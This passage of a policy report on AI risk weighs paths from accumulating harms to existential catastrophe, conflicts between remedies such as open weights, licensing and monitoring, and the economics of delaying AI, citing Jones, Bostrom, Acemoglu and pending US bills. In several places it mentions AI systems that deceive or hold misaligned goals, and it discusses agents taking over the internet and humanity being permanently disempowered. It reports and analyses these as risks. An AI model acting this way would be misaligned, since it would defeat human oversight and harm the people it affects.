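Worldwide loss of influence is the only one of the four that could meet all three tests by itself, and it is existential only if it is permanent. Vredenburgh would also consider how well people live. She argues that a world in which humans survive with terribly low wellbeing, because AI systems have taken most of the resources, should count as an existential threat. Such a world would normally meet the three tests too, since people who could change it presumably would.

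The third test is the most useful in practice because permanence is hard to establish in advance. We can check whether appeals against automated decisions ever succeed, whether elections still change policy and whether a government could replace its AI supplier. If the results get worse in many countries at once, a systemic problem is moving towards an existential one.

### Evidence for one step and for the whole path

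Sienicki and Sienicki break one possible path from smaller harms to existential catastrophe into steps. A local failure spreads to other systems, feedback makes it worse, people lose the ability to coordinate a response, and the resulting catastrophe leads to extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment. They argue that each step needs its own evidence, because any step might not happen. For example, a working backup can stop the failure from spreading, and survivors of a catastrophe can rebuild.

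The evidence is much better for the early steps than for the later ones. The CrowdStrike outage showed that one faulty update can stop computers around the world and that engineers can repair them. It therefore supports the claim that failures spread, but slightly weakens the claim that the damage would be permanent. Mathematical models of linked networks, which Sienicki and Sienicki also discuss, show that two networks that depend on each other can be more fragile than either alone. These models don't cover whether people could rebuild after a failure.

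Suppose a path has five steps, each with a 50% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole path is then 0.5<sup>5</sup>, or about 3%. If new research proves that the first step will happen, the chance rises to about 6%. The research matters, but treating it as proof of the whole path would be a large mistake. Research that proved any step impossible would reduce the chance to zero.

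Sienicki and Sienicki also separate the chance of a worldwide catastrophe from the chance that such a catastrophe would be existential, and they count existential outcomes without one separately. As an invented example, suppose a catastrophe has a 10% chance and 5% of such catastrophes would be existential. That contributes 0.5% to the total existential risk. A 1% chance of a gradual and permanent loss of influence with no catastrophe brings the total to 1.5%. If catastrophes turn out to be twice as likely, the total rises to 2%, not 3%, because the 1% doesn't change.

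The share of catastrophes that become existential can also mislead. Suppose better power grids cut the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 5%, mostly by preventing milder ones, and the chance of an existential one from 0.5% to 0.4%. The existential share rises from 5% to 8%, even though both risks have fallen.

Defenders of the accumulative hypothesis can fairly object that a low probability for one path to catastrophe does not imply a low probability for all paths combined. MISTER is one scenario, and its many details make it very unlikely to happen exactly as Kasirzadeh describes. Other combinations of harms might lead to the same end. But nearly all of them would need the same last step, in which people permanently lose the ability to recover. Identifying more ways for trouble to start does not make up for the lack of evidence about how the damage would become permanent.

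## How the concerns feed one another and where their remedies conflict

### Risk factors

Something can make an existential catastrophe more likely without being one itself. Ord calls this an existential risk factor, and he took the idea from public health. Health statistics count deaths from cancer and heart disease separately, but smoking contributes to both, so researchers also ask how much illness would disappear if nobody smoked. We can ask the same about existential risk:

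contribution of a factor = risk as things stand − risk without the factor

Ord's main example is war between great powers. He puts total existential risk this century at about one in six, and thinks ruling out such a war might remove as much as a tenth of that risk, or about 1.7 percentage points. That reduction may be larger than the risk from all natural causes combined, including asteroids and supervolcanoes. These figures are his own judgements.

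Different factors can contribute to the same risk. Suppose 4 percentage points of risk arise only when a weak regulator oversees a reckless company. Reforming the company would remove all 4 points, and so would strengthening the regulator, but doing both would still remove only 4. People who want to fix institutions and people who want to fix AI models may therefore be trying to reduce the same risk.

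*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argued that the social and political harms of the AI systems of its time may worsen other existential risks, on top of the damage they already do. It proposed ways this could happen but left estimating their likelihood to later research.

### Three links

The first link is that weakened institutions govern dangerous AI badly. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (2025), Loi, Müller and Spielkamp of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch describe a chain in which human rights violations erode democracy, governments lose the ability to coordinate, and they then can't deal with existential threats. The three consider this about as plausible a route to collapse as misaligned AI.

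Even healthy institutions find AI hard to regulate. According to *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026), AI-assisted scams, blackmail and some cyberattacks are already happening, but officials have little systematic data on how common or serious they are. A ministry that has lost its experienced staff would presumably cope worse. The claim that weakened institutions lead to bad regulation is therefore well supported, but there is very little evidence that bad regulation would lead to a catastrophe, and competent regulators in another country might prevent one.

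Second, concentrated power weakens institutions. The best-known mechanism is regulatory capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who defines it as the process "through which special interests affect state intervention in any of its forms". AI regulation is prone to capture because the technology changes fast, a few companies hold most of the resources, and those companies know much more than their regulators. Lawmakers who recognise their ignorance ask experts for help, and many of the experts work for the companies.

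*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that regulators can be captured without bribes. An honest official who hears mostly from one side may come to see the problem as that side does. This mechanism is convincing, but Dal Bó's definition of capture is so broad that it covers almost any successful lobbying, including by patients' groups. To show that AI companies have weakened a regulator, we would need evidence of decisions that served them at the public's expense.

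The third link is that leaders can use fear of catastrophe to justify concentrating power. If extinction is at stake, almost any measure can look proportionate. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a paper by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, makes a similar accusation. Its abstract says that the movement to build artificial general intelligence centralises power while using the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

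Company leaders have warned of extinction while building the technology, but it is harder to show that the warnings made them more powerful. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* offers the simpler explanation that technology executives already had money and influence. It adds that tobacco and energy executives typically played down the dangers of their products, and that warnings of extinction strengthen the case for regulating AI companies. This link is the weakest of the three as an account of how the companies became powerful. It is more plausible as a warning about what a government might do in a future emergency.

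### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harm

Many people who worry about concentrated power and weakened institutions think fears of extinction draw attention and money away from harm that AI is already doing, so they don't regard those who hold such fears as allies.

Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors made this case in March 2023, a few days after the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause. In a statement published by DAIR (2023), Gebru's research institute, they supported some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media. But they objected that the letter "addresses none of the ongoing harms", and listed exploited workers and stolen data, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power. The objection was a little harsh, since the letter had mentioned propaganda and criticised unelected tech leaders.

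Gebru and Torres later developed the argument in their paper on "TESCREAL", their acronym for seven related ideologies. These include transhumanism and longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal (2025) summarises their claim that the pursuit of artificial general intelligence descends from twentieth-century eugenics and diverts resources from more useful research. Gebru and Torres also argue that nobody can design proper tests for a system that is supposed to do everything, so developers should build systems with a well-defined purpose.

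Where an idea came from doesn't settle whether it is true, but the argument about testing works without the history. It would also appeal to many people who fear losing control of AI. Torres shares that fear and has argued that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, Tangermann reports in *Historian Warns That AI Is Likely to Cause Human Extinction*. So someone can take the risk of extinction seriously and still object to how AI companies talk about it.

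Loi and colleagues put more weight on money and access. They report that the foundation Open Philanthropy directed $336 million to AI safety research. Its fellowship programme placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who became one of four senators leading the US Senate's work on AI policy. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) mentions that the Future of Life Institute received more than $600 million and that the British government convened an international summit in 2023.

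Loi and colleagues blame longtermist arithmetic. If someone multiplies even a 1% chance of extinction by countless future generations, no violation of living people's rights can outweigh the result. This is a fair criticism of some longtermists, but not everyone who fears extinction reasons this way.

The sums also don't show that anyone else lost money. A donor who fears extinction might otherwise have paid for research on algorithmic bias, or for malaria nets. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI, found many bold claims with little support, and concluded that such speculation hampers the regulation of tangible harm. But they selected the papers for being about existential risk, so their sample can't show what that work displaced either.

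*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* looks at political decisions and public interest. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks from the largest models but signed several about deepfakes and other current problems. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. Public interest in AI ethics, judged by Google searches, had grown or held steady. This is decent evidence that concern about existential risk has not drawn all attention away from current harms, although one of the researchers works for the Future of Life Institute, and even a vetoed bill takes up hearings and staff time. Some trade-offs are real by the paper's own account, since cleaning biased material out of training data may do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

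### Three experiments with headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential risk, a second read about immediate harm, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, to keep differences in tone from affecting the answers.

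The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harm did not consistently fall:

| Rating of immediate harm after existential headlines | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause it (1–5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
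| Its likelihood (1–10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Its impact if it happened (1–10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Only the rise of 0.18 remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. The fall of 0.42, the only result that supports the distraction claim, came very close to significance, but the larger June experiment did not reproduce it. Participants also consistently thought AI more likely to cause immediate harm than an existential catastrophe.

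The experiments make it unlikely that alarming headlines quickly push other worries out of people's minds. They can't rule out a slower effect from years of coverage, because participants read five headlines once.

A bigger limitation is that worry isn't scarce in the way that money and time are. A person can become more worried about both extinction and deepfakes, but a foundation that spends $7 million of its $10 million for AI grants on preventing takeovers has only $3 million left for everything else, and a parliamentary committee can't hold two hearings in the same hour. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) cites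 the scarcity of research money as a reason to deal with present harm first.

Any distraction probably affects funders and officials more than the public. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that news reports focus more on tangible harm than academic papers do. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have not mobilised people for long, and that concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health.

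It is harder to judge whether safety and ethics research compete for resources. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analysed links among more than 6,000 papers and found that the two fields are largely separate. A grant for one therefore doesn't usually take researchers away from the other, but they may still compete for the same donors and students. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) says that funding strongly influences the divide but does not measure its effect.

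### Remedies that pull in opposite directions

Even people who take all four concerns seriously have to choose between remedies. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, participants picked the three areas of risk, out of 24, that worried them most over the next five years. The top choice was weapons and cyberattacks, picked by 26.8%, followed by centralised power, picked by 23.5%. Random choices would have given each area 12.5%. The obvious response to the first risk is to let fewer people have powerful AI, which conflicts with the obvious response to the second, letting more people have it.

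| Remedy | May reduce | May increase | Possible compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single controlled AI project | Theft, misuse and racing | Concentration of power | Several regulated developers |
| Open weights | Concentration of power | Cyberattacks and weapons | Limited access first, weights later |
| Licences for developers | Release of unsafe models | Dominance of big companies | Licences only for the most capable models |
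| Monitoring of users | Biological and chemical attacks | Repression | Narrow checks under a court's control |

People who agree on the probabilities can still disagree about whether a single project is worth the danger, because the answer depends partly on how bad a human dictatorship would be compared with an AI takeover. Suppose, for illustration, that a single project lowers the chance of an AI takeover from 10% to 6% but raises the chance of a lasting dictatorship from 2% to 8%. The project then reduces expected harm only if a dictatorship would be less than two-thirds as bad as a takeover, because the risk of dictatorship rises by 6 percentage points while the risk of takeover falls by 4.

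Open weights pose a different problem because nobody can recall them once they are published. Anthropic could switch off its best models for every customer within hours, but a developer that discovers a dangerous ability in a published model can't delete the copies on other people's computers. For the same reason, no company or government can cut off a hospital that runs its own copy.

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) describes a compromise in which a developer first offers a model to a few users through its own servers, widens access as monitoring gives it more confidence, and only then publishes the weights. This catches dangers that show up early, but it doesn't help if someone finds a way to misuse the model two years later.

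Licensing raises the problem of capture again. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Dario Amodei's plan to regulate leading laboratories "regulatory capture". The suspicion has some basis, because a fixed cost takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If a licence costs $20 million in tests and legal work, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it, while one with $40 million spends half. But developing a leading system already costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so a licence that applied only to such systems would not be the main thing keeping the smaller company out.

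A rule can benefit the company that proposed it and still be good, so the details matter more than the motive. Sacks's objection would be strong against a licence whose tests the big laboratories wrote and only they could pass. Groups other than AI companies might also capture a licensing office. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* lists lawyers, healthcare firms, schools and media companies among the groups whose interests AI threatens, and they could press the office to keep out useful products.

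Monitoring is the remedy that a bad government could most easily misuse. Uuk and colleagues' list includes checking the identity of people who want access to models with very high potential for misuse, and scanning users' queries for signs of danger, such as requests for viral genomes. A government could use the same system to find everyone who asked how to organise a strike.

Monitoring everyone is also inefficient when attackers are rare. Suppose a billion people use chatbots and 100 of them want to make a biological weapon. A filter that catches 99% of those 100 and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else will flag 99 would-be attackers and about a million innocent people. Investigators would have to look into about 10,000 people for each attacker, and would end up with files on all of them. Checks on customers who order dangerous genetic material would cover far fewer people and be much less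 useful for finding dissidents.

### Measures that help with several concerns

Some measures avoid most of these conflicts. In 2024, Uuk and colleagues asked 76 experts whether 27 measures would reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Depending on the risk, 70–91% agreed that reporting incidents and sharing security information would help. The figures were 62–87% for outside audits before release and 66–75% for protecting whistleblowers. At least 97% considered each of the eight highest-priority measures technically feasible.

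These are opinions about how well the measures would work, based on the survey's assumptions that the law would require them, companies would carry them out properly and competent regulators would oversee them. The last assumption is harder to justify if weakened institutions are part of the problem. Only 7.9% of the experts worked in industry. The newer study of 272 experts ranks risks, so it doesn't update these figures.

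The survey also left out loss of control and concentration of power, but the same measures plausibly help with both. An audit can look for misaligned goals and for secret loyalty to an executive. If the auditor reports to a legislature as well as to the company, lawmakers depend less on the company for expertise, but they gain little if the company chooses and pays the auditor and decides what to reveal.

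Incident reports would give officials some of the data they lack and let one laboratory learn from another's near miss. Whistleblowers can reveal what a company leaves out of its reports. In 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the US financial regulator that the company had used restrictive agreements to keep staff from warning regulators about safety risks, according to a *Washington Post* report cited in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Legal protection for whistleblowers would help expose both a hidden safety problem and an executive's plot. It will help less as AI takes over the work inside these companies, because fewer employees will be placed to notice anything wrong.

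Buying AI from several suppliers protects a hospital from an outage, a government from a company's threat to leave, and an army from a single disloyal system. It doesn't protect them from mistakes that all the models share. This approach also requires several companies to stay in business, and if each of them holds a model that could help to design a weapon, thieves have several places to steal one from. That danger is small for hospital software, but it is serious for the most capable models, and buyers have to weigh it against the danger of depending on one company.

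## Whether slower deployment would reduce the risks

Audits, incident reports and second suppliers take time to arrange, and AI keeps spreading in the meantime. Skeptics conclude that it should spread more slowly. Whether that would help depends on what people do with the extra time and on what they slow down.

### The argument from speed

Harm from AI often appears late. A hospital may find out that its doctors have lost a skill only when the software fails. Institutions also adjust slowly, because a court or ministry needs new rules, money and staff before it can respond. Some mistakes are irreversible, such as publishing the weights of a dangerous model. If AI spreads faster than its effects become visible, people will make commitments they can't reverse before they know whether they should.

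In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. He writes that in four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Congress fits the comparison quite well. Eleven AI bills cleared a House committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-wrote the package, called the process "frustratingly slow".

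Some slow institutions have already adapted to AI, but having to act on poor evidence is a harder problem than being slow. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is difficult to assess, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma." Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

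The evidence also goes out of date. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, and within months ChatGPT alone had far more users. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on regulating AI, suggests partly resolving the dilemma by building the capacity to govern AI now, whether or not the dangers turn out to be large. For example, a government can train inspectors before deciding what they should forbid.

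### What a year of waiting is worth

Suppose that postponing an AI system by a year means losing 1 unit of benefit, that the system has a 5% chance of doing serious harm, and that a year of testing would prevent 60% of such cases. Waiting would then have a 3% chance (0.05 × 0.6) of preventing serious harm.

Suppose waiting loses 1 unit of value and has a 3% chance of preventing a harm. If the harm is irreversible and amounts to a loss of 100 units, waiting saves 3 units on average, three times what it loses. If people can repair the harm for 10 units, waiting saves only 0.3 units on average, and they would do better to go ahead and fix problems as they arise. Waiting breaks even when the harm is about 33 units.

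Another year of delay may not be worthwhile even if the first was. In the irreversible case, a 2% risk remains after the first year of testing. If a second year again caught 60% of the remaining cases, it would save 1.2 units, enough to justify the delay. A third year would save only 0.48 units, which is not enough. These numbers support a two-year delay but not a permanent ban.

The benefit of waiting also depends on how effective the testing is. If a year of testing would prevent only 10% of the harmful cases, waiting would save 0.5 units even when the harm is irreversible. If nobody learns anything during that year, waiting only delays the harm by a year.

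Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, uses this point to explain why he wants to slow down now but saw little sense in the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023. Models then were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so he thinks studying them for these dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in ways researchers can study, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He is probably right about the research, but he neglects other uses of the time, such as writing rules for audits, which lawmakers could have done in 2023 without a dangerous model to study.

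### Acemoglu and Lensman on gradual adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) puts this reasoning into a model of a whole economy. A new technology speeds up productivity growth in every sector that adopts it, but it may also turn out to be disastrously open to misuse. If the disaster happens, some sectors won't be able to go back to the old technology. Nobody knows at the start whether it will happen, but people learn more about the risk over time.

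In this model, the best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, typically starting slowly and speeding up as people become more confident. It makes sense to begin where a failure would do little damage, for example with photo editing before power grids.

Their most surprising result is that faster improvement in a technology calls for slower adoption if the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity. This holds even though people lose more by waiting when a technology improves quickly. If AI has become three times as productive by the time it goes wrong, it does three times as much damage in every sector that can't abandon it.

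Left to themselves, firms adopt AI too quickly because they keep the profits and bear only part of the damage. Quartz reports that Acemoglu and Lensman tentatively favour a tax on machine learning combined with limits on its use in particular sectors. A tax alone would discourage harmless uses as much as dangerous ones.

The case for delay weakens if people learn about AI's risks mainly by using it. A ban on AI in hospitals would prevent hospitals from finding out what goes wrong there. But a trial in three hospitals could provide much of the same information as use in three hundred, so the need to learn from use is a better argument for small trials than for rapid deployment. Small trials are less useful for detecting harms that appear only when nearly everyone uses the same system.

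As another alternative to delay, the economist Joshua Gans offers a model in which rules that apply after harm occurs, especially liability, often work better than restrictions set in advance. Liability lets firms experiment and makes them pay for their mistakes. But no firm could pay for an existential catastrophe, and extinction would leave no one to bring a claim, so liability works much better for repairable harm.

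### Jones on growth and extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones told SIEPR, a research institute at his university, that AI could be more important than electricity or the internet but might also be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks how long people should accept the danger in return for the benefits.

In his simplest model, each year of AI use raises consumption by a rate *g* and carries a probability *δ* of human extinction. People can stop at any time, after which both the growth and the danger end. Let *v* be the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as

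*g* > *δ* × *v*.

Jones uses *g* = 10% and *δ* = 1% as an illustration, and takes *v* to be about 6 in the United States today. *δ* times *v* is then about 6%, which is less than *g*, so in the model people should use AI at first. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so *v* rises. They should stop when *v* reaches 10, because *δ* times *v* then equals *g*.

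How long that takes depends on γ, which economists use to measure how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as consumption rises. At γ = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, while at higher values each doubling adds less than the one before.

| γ | Years of AI use | Consumption multiplied by | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
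| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2% |

With γ = 1, people should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. With γ = 2, they should stop after four and a half years. Economists have long disagreed about γ, and both values are within the usual range. If the annual risk were 2% instead of 1%, people should never start, since 2% × 6 = 12%, which is more than 10%.

The model omits much of the case for delay because it does not allow waiting to make AI safer. It also leaves out future generations, and counting them would make extinction much worse. Tom Houlden's post *'The AI Dilemma'* extends the model to temporary pauses. In August 2025 he found an error in his code, and the corrected version shows that some pauses are worthwhile. This gives some support for delay, but the result depends on the choice of parameters, so it cannot be used to set the length of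 a real pause.

People could also spend money on safety instead of giving up growth. Jones has since studied this option in a paper he cites in his talk *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025). American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $10 million. By that standard, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the average American's annual income.

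Jones also finds that if AI could make people live much longer, even those who care little about getting richer should accept considerably more risk. Extra consumption is a poor reason for people who are already comfortable to risk death, but with life extension they would be risking years of life to gain more of them.

### Lives lost by waiting

The most serious argument against delay is that if slowing AI by a year also slows medicine by a year, some people will die who could have lived. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his own father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

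About 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually prevent a fifth of those deaths, a year's delay would mean 12 million more deaths, or about 0.15% of the people alive today. So a year's delay that cuts the risk of extinction by more than 0.15 percentage points would prevent more deaths than it causes, even if we count only living people and treat every death as equally bad.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes the argument much further. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since everyone alive now will otherwise die of something. If people have 40 years left on average, and superintelligence would give survivors 1,400 years, building it raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97% (1 − 40/1,400).

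That figure compares building superintelligence with never building it, whereas advocates of a delay propose building it later. They need to weigh the deaths during the delay against the risk it would remove. About 0.7% of people die each year. So even if superintelligence would end death altogether, on this simplified version of Bostrom's reasoning, waiting another year is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of catastrophe by more than about 0.7 percentage points.

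Whether to wait depends more on how fast waiting reduces the risk than on how high the risk is. People should wait a year if research in that time would cut a 20% risk to 15%, but they would gain nothing by waiting if no research could reduce it. Bostrom finds that under many assumptions the best plan is to move quickly towards superintelligence and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. This is a reason not to delay research today, but also a reason to make sure that companies can stop later, which they may find very hard in a race.

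Critics have objected to the way he adds up years of life. The same method would justify killing 97% of people now so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, which hardly anyone would accept. The mathematician Olle Häggström calls such acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

Bostrom also counts only people who already exist. In a preface to the online forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he left out the perspective of minimising existential risk and that a complete judgement would have to include it. From that perspective, even a very long delay is a small loss if it makes a catastrophe less likely. Much of the disagreement about speed comes from different views on how much future generations count.

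### China and the leading companies

Amodei's main practical objection to a complete pause is that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that neither the American nor the Chinese government welcomed even Amodei's milder proposal in September. President Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", and Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook".

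The objection that slowing down would let China catch up is stronger for longer delays. The best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are about four months behind the best American ones. If the United States slowed down alone for six weeks, it would give up roughly a third of that lead, and pausing alone for a year would probably eliminate it. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the lead is more secure than this suggests, partly because China might not push far beyond American models if American companies stopped. The United States can also protect its lead by restricting chip exports. Amodei mentions that the two governments have set up a hotline for reporting incidents, which is a modest step towards slowing down together.

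Rivalry with China is a much weaker reason to hurry deployment than to hurry research. A court that tests an AI system for a year before relying on it does not help China build a better one. The delay slightly reduces the developer's sales, which help pay for research, but a few cautious courts and hospitals won't determine which country leads in AI.

Slower deployment could also protect companies that are already ahead, because they can best afford tests and lawyers. Lawmakers can limit this by exempting smaller developers. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a bill that would apply only to systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and, if offered to others, earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year. Because a new model has no earnings from the previous year, the second threshold seems to exempt it when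 people know least about it.

President Trump suggested that strict rules could ruin the leading companies. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) quotes him asking when an industry's leaders had ever called for such regulation.

### Whether organisations already slow AI down

In their November essay, Kapoor and colleagues argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on people and organisations than on the technology. AI may speed up drug discovery, for instance, but clinical trials still take years.

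If they are right, a year's delay in AI might delay cures by much less than a year, which weakens the argument about lost lives. It would also mean that people who want cures sooner should work on speeding up the trials. Kapoor and colleagues suggest asking how computer simulation could make drug testing faster and how regulators could reform their procedures.

They see some value in delay, because it gives people time to shape a technology's effects, but they object to treating the status quo as a goal in itself. Their examples are bans on legal advice from AI and resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They also criticise people who rely mainly on slowing AI progress, because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available regardless. So they want society to prepare for AI that is misaligned or in the wrong hands, and call resilience the most neglected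 defence.

Resilience also reduces the benefit of waiting. If a hospital can run on paper for a week, a failure that might have caused 100 units of harm causes perhaps 10, and the benefit of a year's delay falls from 3 units to 0.3. Preparation can therefore replace some delay. But preparation takes time too, and a hospital that has already dismissed the staff who knew the paper system would have to train new ones.

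Kapoor and colleagues' argument applies best to hospitals, courts and ministries, which change slowly. It is much less reassuring about AI companies, which can use a new model the day they finish training it, and about criminals, who don't need institutional approval. Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, but they doubt that it is close. In their first tests, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading AI agents had produced. But those tests covered open-ended research, where agents are weakest, and agents are already speeding up well-defined work inside AI companies.

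### What the proposals of 2026 would slow

*Pacing the Frontier*, which AI company employees signed in July, called for an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research, not for an immediate slowdown. These tools might include ways to verify that a company or country is keeping a promise to slow down. Few would risk making such a promise if they couldn't check that others were keeping theirs.

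Amodei's plan is more specific. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but asks Congress for a law with five elements, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) summarises:

- Companies would have to assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally.
- Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
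- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like that of employees.
- Companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.
- Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before making their models more capable.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days. That could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). If a new model makes research 50% faster, a company that waits 14 days gives up about a week's progress, and one that waits 90 days gives up about six weeks'. The 14-day wait is therefore mostly a trial of the policy, though a 90-day wait would meaningfully restrain a company.

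Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic has also postponed the start of training for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. It has paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. These delays are evidence that a leading company can slow down without waiting for its rivals, but they don't show that it could do so for long. Anthropic can also end them at any time.

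Three proposals in Congress would make some restraints compulsory. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three bills and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside companies to test models even before internal use. It would also let the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight of AI research. The draft would make developers liable for unintended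 harm their models cause to others.

In the table, "use" means the use of models that companies have already released.

| Proposal | Slows research? | Slows release? | Slows use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee letter | Only if governments later use the tools | No | No |
| Amodei's plan | Yes | Yes, if a model fails its tests | No |
| FRONTIER Act | In its original version, only in an emergency | Yes, for dangerous models | No |
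| MONITOR Act | Not directly | Yes, for every advanced model | No |
| SAFE AI Act | Yes, if the regulator sets limits | Yes, for dangerous models | No |

All five proposals mainly address existential risk, especially loss of control. Amodei's plan and the SAFE AI Act go furthest because they cover models a company uses only internally. A licence for public release would not have stopped the Hugging Face hack. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the hack, would not have covered it. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill applies to systems companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing.

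The proposals do less about systemic risk, because testing a single model cannot reveal, for example, that every hospital in a country depends on it. Tests before release may still catch a model that is dangerously good at hacking, and liability gives developers a reason to prevent harm to third parties.

Their effect on concentrated power is mixed. A wait before internal use would shorten the head start a company gets from secret models, and evaluators inside the company might notice an executive's attempt to misuse them. But the three bills would let officials of one government decide which models the public may have, so courts or a legislature would need to check those decisions.

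Zvi doubts that some of the safeguards would be very effective. A company could write a risk report that technically complies with the law but reveals little, and he says companies have not given embedded evaluators the full access they promised.

Timing is another weakness. In September Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of badly aligned agents might be able to take over the internet. Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect until 18 months after it became law, although the Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt development. In *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), AP expects Democrats to have a chance to pass AI rules when they take control of Congress in January, but President Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back. The accord that he and company leaders signed in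 September is voluntary.

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders consider all of this too weak and want to ban superintelligence permanently. Their ban would remove the danger if every country enforced it, but it would also give up the benefits forever. The case for waiting, by contrast, supports a delay only while people are still learning enough to justify it.

None of the five main proposals would do much for courts, schools or workers, because the harm to them comes mostly from models that are already on sale. Slowing that harm would require limits on particular uses, like the sector restrictions that Acemoglu and Lensman favour. Without slowing AI research, a legislature could, for example, forbid a benefits office to replace its caseworkers with an AI system until the office has shown that it can find and correct the system's mistakes.
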